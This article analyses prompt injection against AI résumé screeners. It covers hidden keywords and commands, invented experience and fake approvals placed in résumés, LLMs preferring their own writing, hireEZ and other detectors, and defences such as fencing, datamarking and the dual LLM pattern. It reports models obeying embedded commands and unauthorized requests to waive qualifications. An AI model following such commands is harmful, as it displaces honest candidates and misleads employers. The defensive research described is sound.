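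In an example from Milli and colleagues, grammatical errors in a job application may suggest that a native speaker was careless, but a careful candidate who learned the language later may make them too. A screener that penalizes errors will underrate some qualified people who learned the language later, and a stricter standard makes their disadvantage worse.

Milli and colleagues' evidence from real data comes from lending. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold for a loan therefore widened the difference in burden between the two groups. The researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score by one point, so this result illustrates the difference in burden but doesn't measure it. Hu and colleagues' results are entirely theoretical.

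Hu and colleagues found that when an employer subsidises adaptation for candidates who struggle with it, for instance through free résumé coaching, both they and the other candidates can end up worse off. Because padding is now easier, the employer raises its standard, everyone has to pad more, and only the employer benefits. *To Give or Not to Give* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a subsidy that pays for real improvement and leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged. More people then improve, and the difference in cost between the groups shrinks towards zero as the subsidy grows. By that reasoning, a free payroll course would do more good than free coaching on how to describe payroll experience.

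The theory fits hidden text less well, because hidden text takes almost no effort. If Joan can add ten keywords in white type, she can add thirty, so a higher bar excludes only candidates who won't use the trick. An employer in that position should give less weight to anything a candidate can easily fake. The inequality also depends less on money than on knowing the trick and being willing to risk rejection if a recruiter finds it. Baxi and colleagues worry that people who already face barriers have less access to coaching on such tactics. That is plausible, but the hireEZ data can't confirm it, because they are broken down by experience, education and region, not by income or first language.

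Employers sometimes keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot about a rule from its decisions. Secrecy may also make the inequality worse, since a candidate with a friend in the hospital group's personnel office will learn the criteria before Derek does. Other defences can also disadvantage honest candidates if they flag them by mistake or discard honest evidence along with the manipulation.

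### Résumés written by AI

In a January 2025 Canva survey, 57% of respondents said they had used AI to create their résumé. Canva sells design tools, so it has an interest in the result, but even half that figure would be many times the 1% of résumés with hidden text. If screeners favour AI-written résumés even moderately, that preference could change more candidates' rankings than hidden commands do.

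In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed the summary, the short paragraph where candidates describe themselves, and had each of nine models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of the candidate's two summaries, the human-written one or its own. Because models may favour longer answers or whichever comes first, the researchers limited the length of the AI summaries and randomized the order.

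Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than human-written ones. Some of this preference could be deserved, since an AI tool may describe the same career more clearly. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still had a preference of between 67% and 82%. Each figure is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own about 91 times in 100. The smaller Mistral-7B had a preference of 28%, which means about 64 times in 100.

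Statistical adjustment can't account for everything that makes writing good, so Xu and colleagues also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries. The models often chose their own version even when the human judges preferred the human-written one. This is useful support, but only three people judged each comparison, with 30 pairs apiece. The comparisons also didn't include a job description, so they show a preference for a style of writing, not who suits a job.

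To estimate the effect on interviews, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with a human summary and once with an AI summary, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting. If "more likely" means a relative increase, as it ordinarily does, AI versions took an average of about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two under a neutral model. But elsewhere in the paper the phrase means a difference in percentage points, which would put the average at about 2.6 to 3.5. Candidates who write their own summaries lose places on either reading, but they lose far more on the second.

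Most job seekers don't have AI write a summary from scratch. In a second version of the test, the models only improved the wording of the existing summary. The preference was smaller overall but still above 90% for some models, before or after the adjustment for quality. So a candidate who adds no new facts and hides nothing may still gain a large advantage.

The case for a candidate using the same model as the employer is less clear. Models' preferences for their own summaries over another model's were weaker and inconsistent. After the adjustment for writing quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama's and 12% over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when quality was measured by human judgments. The models may mostly favour a style that AI tools share. Having a model choose between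 a human's summary and another model's could have tested this, but Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. This cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek's only from 72% to 60%. The other was to have the model vote alongside two very small models that showed little preference for their own writing, which brought all three preferences down to between 23% and roughly 30%. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because two voters choosing at random would halve any preference by overruling the large model a quarter of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the panel chose better summaries, which an employer would want to know before adopting it.

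Human recruiters may reward good writing too. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and others in which help with résumé writing increased hiring. But Stoller (2026), in *Your résumé looks like a perfect match*, reports that hiring managers may treat a perfect match as a red flag and rely on the interview instead. A polished résumé that helps a candidate with the software could therefore count against them with the recruiter.

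### A second edit for every candidate

AI tools also differ in quality, and some candidates can pay for better ones. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, had several models improve technology résumés without adding facts, then scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares a résumé's wording with a job description. The more expensive models generally raised scores more. For a product manager job, editing by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of résumés from people in a different occupation to about the level of unedited résumés from qualified people. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo made little difference. A second edit by the same model also had little effect on scores, because the first had already standardized the language and layout.

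Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer should edit every résumé with its own model and count whichever version scores higher. Each candidate then has two chances, or "tickets", to pass. Suppose Joan's premium tool has a 60% chance of lifting her résumé over the bar and Derek's free tool has a 20% chance, a gap of 40 percentage points. The employer's edit has a 50% chance for either of them. Joan now fails only if both edits fail:

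- Joan passes with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8.
- Derek passes with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The gap falls from 40 points to 20. In general, the scheme multiplies the gap by the chance that the employer's edit fails, so it can't make the gap wider. This assumes that an AI edit completely replaces a résumé's style and leaves the facts unchanged. If some of Joan's premium polish survived the employer's edit, she would keep more of her advantage.

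The employer's edit also helps unqualified candidates, so the employer might have to raise its hiring threshold and lose the benefit. Cohen and colleagues show that the employer can keep the threshold unchanged if its model is no better than the candidates' best tool. They also prove that repeating the edit many times removes the gap entirely if the employer's model is at least as good as that tool. Both conditions hold only when the model and the tool are equally good. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the scheme may also work in cases the proofs don't cover.

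Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. They randomly gave half the candidates GPT-4o and the rest a weaker model or none, then repeated the analysis over 500 random splits of the data. These are the results for qualified candidates, meaning those whose occupation matched the job:

| Job, and the tool of the disadvantaged half | Qualified candidates accepted, before → after | Gap between the halves in points, before → after |
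| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer, no AI | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| Designer, GPT-4o mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 |
| Project manager, no AI | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| Project manager, GPT-4o mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |

The scheme helped most when half the candidates had no AI, and it made little difference when that half had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time. Unequal access may therefore be a smaller problem when the free tools are good. Cohen and colleagues point out that this could change if companies keep much better models for paying customers.

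The low acceptance rates are a bigger concern than the gaps between groups, because a scheme can treat two groups equally and still reject most qualified candidates. Even after the second edit, the system rejected 62% of the qualified designers in the best case and at least 86% of the qualified project managers, partly because Cohen and colleagues set the threshold to exclude nearly all unqualified candidates. Resume Matcher compares words, so the results may not apply to an LLM screener, which might score its own edit higher for the reasons Xu and colleagues describe.

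A second edit wouldn't solve the problem of hidden text, because the employer's model would read that text too. The model could copy an invented job into the clean version or follow a hidden command while editing.

### Self-defence or deceit?

Applicants who defend hidden text usually point to employers' own use of AI. Fame Razak, a London consultant who got five interview invitations after adding a command, told the New York Times, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old whose hidden command a British recruiter found, said no human would have reviewed his application otherwise. "You just need that first chance," he said. Fortune described white keywords as a way to "fight back" against employers who demand endless interviews and work tests and then screen with AI.

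Candidates have reason to be frustrated. Peditto, whom The Independent interviewed, gives the example of a job with 500 applicants. Even if only a tenth are good, the employer won't interview all 50 of them. Many capable people will get a rejection or no answer, and they may never learn whether a person read their application. The AI screener's assessment of them may also be close to arbitrary, since the models that Mu and colleagues compared often disagreed about honest candidates.

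Many recruiters consider hidden text dishonest. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and rejects the applicants. "I want candidates who are presenting themselves honestly," she said. But Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found Oliver's command, phoned him about it and described the conversation as partly an apology and partly a laugh. Taylor said some managers admire the trick as original thinking, while others consider it deceitful.

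Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) puts hidden text in a grey area between tailoring a résumé, which career coaches encourage, and falsifying it. Some candidates argue that hidden keywords aren't lies because the words relate to the job. This is reasonable if the candidate has the skill, but it doesn't explain why they need to hide it. If Joan knows pension administration, hiding the words gains her little beyond a tidier page, because the software can read visible text just as easily and the recruiter can then ask her about the skill.

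Employers' own use of AI is also a weaker justification for hidden commands than it first appears, because the commands harm other applicants. Derek, who lost his interview in the earlier example, did nothing to Joan and didn't choose the software. The comparison with self-defence would be better if only the employer were harmed.

Hidden text is a poor way to correct a screener's mistakes, because it works whether or not the candidate deserves the place. In the DeepSeek tests, it helped less experienced candidates most. A defender could argue that the screener was going to reject good people anyway, so Joan's hidden sentence only changes which ones. This has some force if Joan and Derek are equally good, because then the employer loses nothing and Derek's loss equals Joan's gain. But Joan can't know that they are equal, since she hasn't seen the other applications.

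Applicants have a fair complaint against employers who reject them through software that nobody checks. If a candidate gets past such software with visible, truthful wording, others lose little that they would have kept under a better screener. Polishing an application with AI is harder to judge, because it is open and often truthful but may still lower the ranking of people who write their own. Few would call it deceit, and an employer that objects to its effects can change the screener without having to catch the applicants who used AI.

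## Can hidden text be found reliably?

Software can check a résumé for white or tiny text for a fraction of a cent, and most of what it flags looks like an attempt to influence the screening. Nobody knows how much it misses, and it can't identify who put the text there. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built two detectors for hireEZ and checked samples of the results by hand. hireEZ now uses both in its products.

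### Two ways to look for hidden text

The Hybrid Cascade Detector, or cascade detector, starts with four measurements of each piece of text in a PDF. Two of them concern formatting. The detector flags very small type, for example below 4 points, and text whose colour is too close to the background. A colour is a set of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the distance between two colours is

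d = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 15. Black is about 442 from white, while a very pale grey with red, green and blue all at 250 is 8.7 from white.

The other two measurements are based on what appears on the page. The detector draws the area where the text should be and measures how much the brightness of the pixels varies. A standard deviation below 3 means the area is almost uniform, so a person couldn't read anything there. The detector also counts the pixels that differ from the background and flags the text if they cover less than 1.5% of the area. These checks can catch text that has a normal size and colour in the file but doesn't show on the page, for instance because it is transparent.

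About 2% of résumés contain something that these rules flag. The detector sends only the flagged excerpts to an LLM, which labels each one as an attempt to manipulate AI screening or as an accident. The detector flags the whole résumé if the LLM labels any excerpt as an attempt. About 1% of résumés end up flagged this way, so the LLM must clear roughly half of those it checks.

Sending only excerpts keeps the cost down, but the model has to judge intent from a few words, which may themselves include a command. Barach cites researchers who argue that an LLM is an unreliable detector because it may follow the instructions it is supposed to catch. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants don't know how the system works. This assumption is realistic for people who copy a line from social media, but less so for someone who has read about the detector.

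The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, or comparison detector, converts the pages to images, extracts the text separately and gives both to a model that can read images. The model has to find extracted text that a person wouldn't see in the images and judge whether someone hid it deliberately. The detector has no rules about size or colour, so in principle it can catch a method of hiding that nobody has written a rule for.

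With GPT-5, the cascade detector took an average of 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé, while the comparison detector took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. Checking 200,000 résumés would cost about $20 with the cascade detector and $2,680 with the comparison detector. Even $2,680 is small compared with the cost of recruiters' time, so speed is probably the bigger obstacle.

The comparison detector also failed often. It sent each résumé to the model in a single request with a time limit. Only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the matching dataset got a valid result from both detectors, mainly because of timeouts. Zhang and colleagues say the failures mostly involved unusually long résumés, for example of more than 20 pages. But a quarter of applicants surely don't write résumés that long, so the detector probably timed out on many ordinary files too. Comparing one page at a time would make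 each request smaller but require more requests.

### How often is a flag right?

To check the detectors, reviewers looked at samples from each group of results:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

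The detectors agreed that 98.6% of the résumés were clean, mostly because hidden text is rare. Of the 878 résumés that at least one detector flagged, they agreed on 517, or 59%.

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that really contain manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by applying the rates in the samples to the full groups:

- Cascade detector: (517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 = 86.1%
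- Comparison detector: (517 × 1.00 + 41) / 602 = 92.7%

These estimates seem sound, with two reservations. The reviewers started from the excerpt that a detector had marked, so they knew its verdict before they gave their own. The samples also came only from the matching dataset, although Zhang and colleagues used the cascade detector for their whole count of 2,030 flagged résumés.

The comparison detector is more precise partly because it flags fewer résumés. By the same estimates, about 724 of the 878 résumés flagged by at least one detector contained manipulation. The cascade detector found 94% of these and the comparison detector found 77%. Every résumé in the sample that both detectors flagged did contain manipulation, but an employer that acted only when both agreed would miss about 29% of the manipulated résumés that the two found between them.

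### How much do both detectors miss?

Calculating a detector's recall, the share of all manipulated résumés that it finds, requires knowing how many of the 61,151 cleared résumés contain hidden text. The reviewers compared the extracted text with the visible page for 100 of them and found no hidden text. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that missed cases are rare.

A sample of 100 is too small to show this. Suppose one in every 100 cleared résumés contained hidden manipulation. The detectors would then have missed about 610, nearly as many as they found, yet a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. The usual 95% limit is the miss rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

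(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

Three percent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the 878 that the detectors flagged. At that limit, the cascade detector would have found only about 27% of the manipulated résumés. At least 97% of cleared résumés are probably clean, but the missed cases could still outnumber the cases found.

Comparing two separate catches, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations, gives a more optimistic estimate. The cascade detector found 517 of the 558 genuine cases that the comparison detector found, or 93%. If it did equally well on the cases that the comparison detector missed, the two together missed only about 13 résumés (166 × 41 / 517). This assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is doubtful. Both start from extracted text and rely on GPT-5 to judge intent, so a résumé that one misses may well be missed by the other.

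A larger check would narrow the range. If reviewers examined 250 cleared résumés and found no hidden text, the 95% upper limit on missed cases would fall to about 730, roughly the number the detectors found. With 2,500 résumés, it would fall to about 73. Reading that many would be tedious, but a company that processes millions of applications could do it.

A detector can miss hidden text if its extraction program produces different words from the screener's. An employer should therefore check the text that its own screener receives. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, also found that the existing filters they tested caught only some kinds of hidden text.

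### Detectors made for commands

Several general tools already look for prompt injection in text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether a text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model with extra training to make it sensitive to injected instructions, and treats its reaction as the alarm. Zhang and colleagues ran all three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. The numbers of flagged résumés below follow from the published rates:

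| Detector | Résumés flagged | Manipulated résumés found | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 | 7% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 5 | 5% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | About 9,700 | 87 | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel flagged a larger share of clean résumés than of manipulated ones here. Its precision and recall were both lower than if it had flagged every résumé, which would have given a precision of 1% and a recall of 100%.

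PromptArmor and PromptGuard failed mainly because they look for commands. Only 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching dataset contain one, so a tool that found every command and nothing else would have a recall of about 10%. Any detector that reads only the extracted text will miss hidden keywords, because they look the same there as visible ones.

Detectors can miss hidden instructions as well as keywords. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested PromptGuard on text extracted from computer-generated PDFs containing hidden instructions, and it found only 25% of the instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long résumé also makes a short injection harder to find.

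The test at hireEZ favours the new detectors. Its 100 manipulated résumés were ones that both new detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed, and its 9,900 clean résumés came from those that both had cleared, so the two would automatically get perfect scores. A command that both had missed would count as a false alarm if PromptArmor found it, and Zhang and colleagues don't report checking the 11 apparent false alarms from PromptArmor and PromptGuard. Even if some of those were real manipulation, the general tools still did poorly, because they missed at least 93 of the 100 confirmed cases. But the comparison can't show how well the new detectors would do on manipulation found in another way.

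### Independent tests of document checks

Murray developed a separate tool, PhantomLint, that compares extracted text with the visible page. It looks for passages similar to a short list of suspicious phrases, such as one recommending the candidate. For each match, it makes an image of the smallest area containing the passage and runs character recognition on the image. Suspicious words that are in the file but not in the recognized text count as hidden.

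PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference, a rate of about 0.09%. It found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, 65 of them CVs. Those documents came mostly from web searches for well-known injection phrases, so they were the kind the tool was most likely to catch. PhantomLint would normally miss a hidden list of skills, because it checks visibility only after finding a suspicious phrase. It took an average of 44 seconds per document on Murray's collection and 68 on the conference papers, far longer than the cascade detector.

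Two of the three false alarms came from misread letters outside the English alphabet. Such letters are common in the names and addresses of applicants from many countries, so an employer should test whether a detector flags those applicants more often.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector combines the extracted text with details of how the PDF places and draws it. In their test, it found 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Because manipulation is rare, the same rates would produce mostly false flags. Among 10,000 résumés with 100 manipulated ones, about 400 of the 500 flagged applicants would be innocent.

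Real files might produce fewer false alarms. Based on the published accuracy figures, nearly all 78 false alarms were harmless counterparts that the researchers had made to match the injected files, rather than untouched originals. An employer's false-alarm rate would depend on how many honest résumés have similar oddities. Tests on generated one-page documents can't establish that, or how the detector would handle unfamiliar methods. When the researchers trained the detector without acrostics, which spread the hidden message through other text, it ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

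### Hidden text without a guilty applicant

The hireEZ detectors make different kinds of mistakes. The cascade detector's false alarms usually involve text that is hard to see but has an innocent origin, such as a watermark fragment, so a reviewer has to work out why it is there. The comparison detector often flags visible text as hidden, especially when it has a lot of text to compare, but a reviewer can dismiss that mistake by looking at the page.

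Even a confirmed case of hidden text doesn't show that the applicant meant to cheat. The reviewers judged intent from the words and how they were hidden, but they couldn't tell from these whether the applicant had added the text or downloaded it with a template. According to Kingery, the researchers don't attribute malicious intent to the applicants.

Someone other than the applicant may have added the hidden text. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) quotes Max Leaming of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, who said, "I'm not gonna call any of this malicious." Leaming pointed out that the text may have been added by recruiters, who earn money when an applicant gets a job, or by services that send out résumés. A command addressed to an AI system is strong evidence that somebody wanted to influence the screening, but weaker evidence that the applicant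 did.

### What should an employer do with a flag?

The Star reported that some recruiters automatically reject applicants who hide text. With 10,000 applicants and the rates from the hireEZ test, the cascade detector would flag about 128, about 18 of them wrongly. Automatic rejection would turn away all 18, along with any applicants whose template or agency added the hidden text. Some of these applicants would have been rejected anyway, but the employer would never find out which. Dartmouth warns applicants that they may be blacklisted, so one mistake could also harm later applications.

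A fairer response is to remove the hidden text and score the visible résumé. This takes away the advantage without anyone having to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat. If the text was a watermark fragment, an honest applicant loses nothing. A person should first confirm that the text is hidden, because the comparison detector can mistake visible text for hidden text, and a visible qualification could then be deleted.

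The employer can check more carefully at little extra cost by running the cascade detector on every résumé and the comparison detector only on those the first one flags. For 100,000 résumés, the first pass would cost about $10 and the second about $17. If both detectors flag a résumé, a false alarm would be unlikely. If only the cascade detector flags it, the employer still shouldn't clear the applicant, because 60% of the sampled cases of this kind were genuine.

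The recruiter should see the excerpt next to the page it came from. Barach treats detection as evidence for a human reviewer and counts a false alarm against a real candidate as a harm in itself. If the hidden text contains a relevant qualification, the recruiter can ask about it. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, phoned an applicant about a hidden command and learned more from the call than he could have from a detector.

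Vendors tend to sound more certain than the evidence supports. Leaming told Dodds that ManpowerGroup would find hidden text "wherever it is", but less than two weeks earlier The Star had reported that some commands still got past the company's systems and were discovered only later. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to ask vendors how they detect hidden text, including text embedded in images, and to test screening tools regularly for manipulated results. An employer should also ask how many cleared résumés the vendor has checked by hand, because a low number of detections could mean either that few applicants hide text or that the detector misses most of it.

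## Can a screener be built that ignores orders from candidates?

Nobody has yet built a language model that ignores a candidate's orders every time, but developers can make a screener much less likely to obey them and limit the harm when it does. The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt, and the strongest is a design that gives the model reading the résumé almost no power.

### A warning and extra training

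Mu and colleagues tested two defences against their own manipulations. One was a sentence telling the model to rate anyone who tries to cheat the system as no match. The other, Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS), trains a model to detect instructions that don't belong in a text.

The training data consisted of 10,000 exchanges from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with an unrelated request inserted at a random point. In one example, a request to list smartphone features was inserted into a question about aircraft parts. The model learned to point out the inserted request instead of following it. These requests were harmless, so the model couldn't find them by looking for bad intentions. That suits recruiting, where an instruction to rate someone a strong match also looks harmless. The training also doesn't require a collection of manipulated résumés.

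Without a defence, manipulation succeeded about 42% of the time, averaged over the four types and four places. The warning lowered this by 10.1 percentage points, the training by 15.4 and the two together by 26.3, to about 16%. These are the rates for each type, in percent:

| Type of manipulation | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed keywords | 16.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
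| Instruction | 30.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Invented experience | 41.1 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewritten requirements | 80.9 | 80.7 | 54.6 | 41.1 |

The warning had almost no effect on rewritten requirements, perhaps because the model treated them as changes made by the employer rather than manipulation by the candidate.

These tests probably used Qwen3 without reasoning, since the model accepted 46.2% of honest candidates, the same share as Qwen3 in another of the researchers' comparisons. The warning's effect varied widely across models. On GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it cut the success rate of instructions from 82.6% to 8.4%, but it cut the success rate of invented experience only from 99.6% to 85.9%. An employer therefore can't assume that a warning that works against instructions will also work against invented experience.

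Both defences also caused the screener to falsely reject honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted. The share of honest candidates it rated at least a potential match fell from 46.2% to 33.7% with the warning, 35.9% after the training and 26.8% with both. Together, the defences made it reject about two in five of the honest candidates it had accepted before.

That is a poor trade-off when few applicants cheat. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten hide text, about the share in the hireEZ data. By these averages, the combined defence would stop two or three of the ten from getting a higher rating and reject about 190 honest candidates who would otherwise have passed.

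Mu and colleagues advise employers to adjust their acceptance thresholds to allow for this. An employer that always interviews the top ten candidates might lose less, because a model can become stricter with everyone without changing their ranking. It is unknown whether these defences preserve the ranking. Some of the rejected candidates may have been unsuitable anyway, but neither defence was designed to judge qualifications, so there is little reason to think it removed the right people.

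The wording of the warning may explain some of the losses. It instructs the model to reject cheats, so an honest candidate whom the model wrongly flags gets the lowest rating. The same mistake would do less harm under a rule to ignore commands and rate everything else. The training may have a similar weakness. In Mu and colleagues' example, the trained model asks the user about the stray request and doesn't answer the original question. A screener that did this would not finish its rating.

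Some of the improvement in security may also come from the model being stricter in general. If it marks everyone down, fewer manipulated résumés will rise above the ratings they had before the defence. Mu and colleagues don't say whether they used those earlier ratings or new ones for comparison.

### Marking the résumé as data

Channel separation means keeping candidate material apart from the employer's instructions so that the model treats it only as evidence. In the simplest version, the software puts the résumé between two markers and tells the model that everything between them is data. Barach's ResumeShield, which calls this a fence, also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé. Otherwise, a candidate could write the closing marker to end the fenced block early and continue in the employer's part of the prompt. The fence adds only about 220 characters.

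ResumeShield has three filters as well. They drop text that a browser wouldn't display, clean up invisible and look-alike characters, and black out phrases that resemble known commands. Barach tested the parts separately on 72 synthetic résumés with commands in them:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Blacking out known commands | 61.1% |
| Dropping undisplayed text | 33.3% |
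| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |

The zero results from how Barach built his simulated screener, which followed every command it recognized outside the fence and none inside it. The test therefore confirms that the software put all the candidate's text inside the fence but, as Barach acknowledges, it can't show whether a language model would ignore commands inside the fence.

The 16.7% result for the filters amounts to 12 résumés, and the pattern of results suggests that all 12 contained visible, reworded commands. A candidate can get past both a filter for known phrases and a filter for hidden text by writing an unfamiliar command in ordinary black type, but a recruiter who opens the résumé will then see it. The risk of being seen is a weaker deterrent when an agent writes to the candidate before any recruiter has opened the file.

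### Who may change the rules?

Roy and colleagues tested separation on real language models, treating the problem as one of authority. An administrator in the personnel department may waive a job requirement, an ordinary recruiter may ask for an assessment but not a waiver, and a résumé has no authority. A screener that refused every request to change a decision would resist manipulation, but it would also block legitimate exceptions.

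In their design, the application checks the user's identity and passes it to the model separately from anything the user typed. Another part of the system prepares the résumé and labels it as candidate material. The model assesses the evidence, and the system records the model's findings, the rules it applied and any exception. If an administrator waives the payroll certificate for Joan Pettit, the record should say that the administrator waived it, not that Joan holds one.

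The full audit used 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and four open-weight models. Roy and colleagues tested requests from inside the organization on 56 of the résumés, half of which lacked three required qualifications. An unauthorized user asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Stating who was allowed to make which changes cut this to 6%, and marking the user's words as a request cut it to about 1%. Three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorized user. The models rarely treated users as administrators just because they typed that they were.

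To test candidates' commands, the researchers put text at the top, middle or end of a résumé. Some of it demanded a place on the shortlist, some claimed that a manager had approved an exception, and some told the model to accept loosely related experience as enough. They presented the résumé in five ways:

- as ordinary text with no protection
- with a warning that the résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions
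- with the warning and a marker at each end of the résumé
- with the warning and a special character in place of every space in the résumé
- with the warning and the whole résumé in Base64, a code that the model has to decode

Datamarking replaces the spaces in a candidate's text with a marker. This labels every word as the candidate's, so the model doesn't have to rely on a marker two pages earlier.

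Roy and colleagues report that such measures reduced compliance with embedded commands from about 96% to below 6%, but the effect varied widely by model. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed commands in a résumé. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed none once the prompt contained the warning, with or without datamarking. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed much less often when the warning and datamarking were combined, while Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to obey even with both.

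The two headline figures more likely describe the cases in which protection helped most than the average over all four models. An average of 96% would require every model to obey at least 84% of the time, but only three obeyed often.

A separate check gives exact counts of how often each model reversed its original decision when a request from an insider or in a résumé went against it. MiniMax reversed 42 of 533 decisions (7.9%), Nemotron 19 of 411 (4.6%), DeepSeek 24 of 630 (3.8%) and GPT-OSS 8 of 617 (1.3%). These counts combine both sources of requests, and it isn't clear which protections were in place, so they are only a rough guide to how the models compare.

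This is still the best evidence that separation can work on résumés without retraining the model. It also suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the choice of marking. But Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of commands, and nobody tried to get around the defence. They also didn't measure whether datamarking changes the ratings of honest candidates. The false rejections that Mu and colleagues reported show why an employer should check this first.

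### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Markers and permission rules are still text in a prompt, and the model may disregard them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Its main principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. For a résumé assistant, it compares four designs:

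| Design | What a command in a résumé can still do | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model reads all the résumés together | Promote the applicant and discredit others | None for the recruiter, but the model may cope with only a few dozen résumés |
| Similarity matching picks the best few | Nothing, because no language model reads it | Ranks only by similarity, and having a model summarize the finalists brings the risk back |
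| A separate model turns each résumé into fixed fields or a score | Change the applicant's own fields or score | Gives a ranking but no written summary |
| One model writes a summary template, and isolated models supply the values | Change the applicant's own values | A good template may take the recruiter considerable effort |

The last design, called the dual LLM pattern, divides the work between a privileged model and quarantined ones. Suppose the hospital group wants a sentence about its best payroll candidate. The privileged model sees the recruiter's request and the job advertisement but no résumés. It writes a template such as "X has Y more years of payroll experience than the next candidate", along with a small program that does the subtraction. One quarantined model then reads Joan's résumé and another reads Derek Oyelaran's, and each returns a number. Joan's command never reaches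 the privileged model, but it can still make the model reading her résumé report sixteen years when she has six. The summary would then repeat the error in the employer's wording.

*Design Patterns* calls the second and third designs robust, arguing that a candidate could also rise in the ranking by sending an especially good résumé. This is reasonable as a claim about computer security, since Joan can't damage the system or discredit other applicants. But Derek can still lose his interview if a command raises only Joan's score.

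Fixed fields do make a false value easier to catch. *Design Patterns* suggests data attribution, which means showing the passage behind each value. A recruiter who checks the passage behind Joan's sixteen years will find a command, or text that isn't on the visible page. Ordinary code could also calculate the total from her job dates and compare it with the model's figure.

Models can fill in fields wrongly even without manipulation. In another part of their audit, Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications from each résumé and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. MiniMax recognized the removals 26% of the time and DeepSeek 87%. An employer that chooses this design should test the fields on honest résumés before relying on them.

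The dual LLM pattern is more useful for an agent with tools, because the privileged model can plan the steps before any résumé enters the system. A résumé could still alter the content of a message, however. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such designs can't handle tasks in which the untrusted text has to determine the next step. If Joan writes that she needs an interpreter for her interview, an agent whose plan has no step for arranging one must leave it to a person. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most couldn't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads during the task, and that 33 required extra computation.

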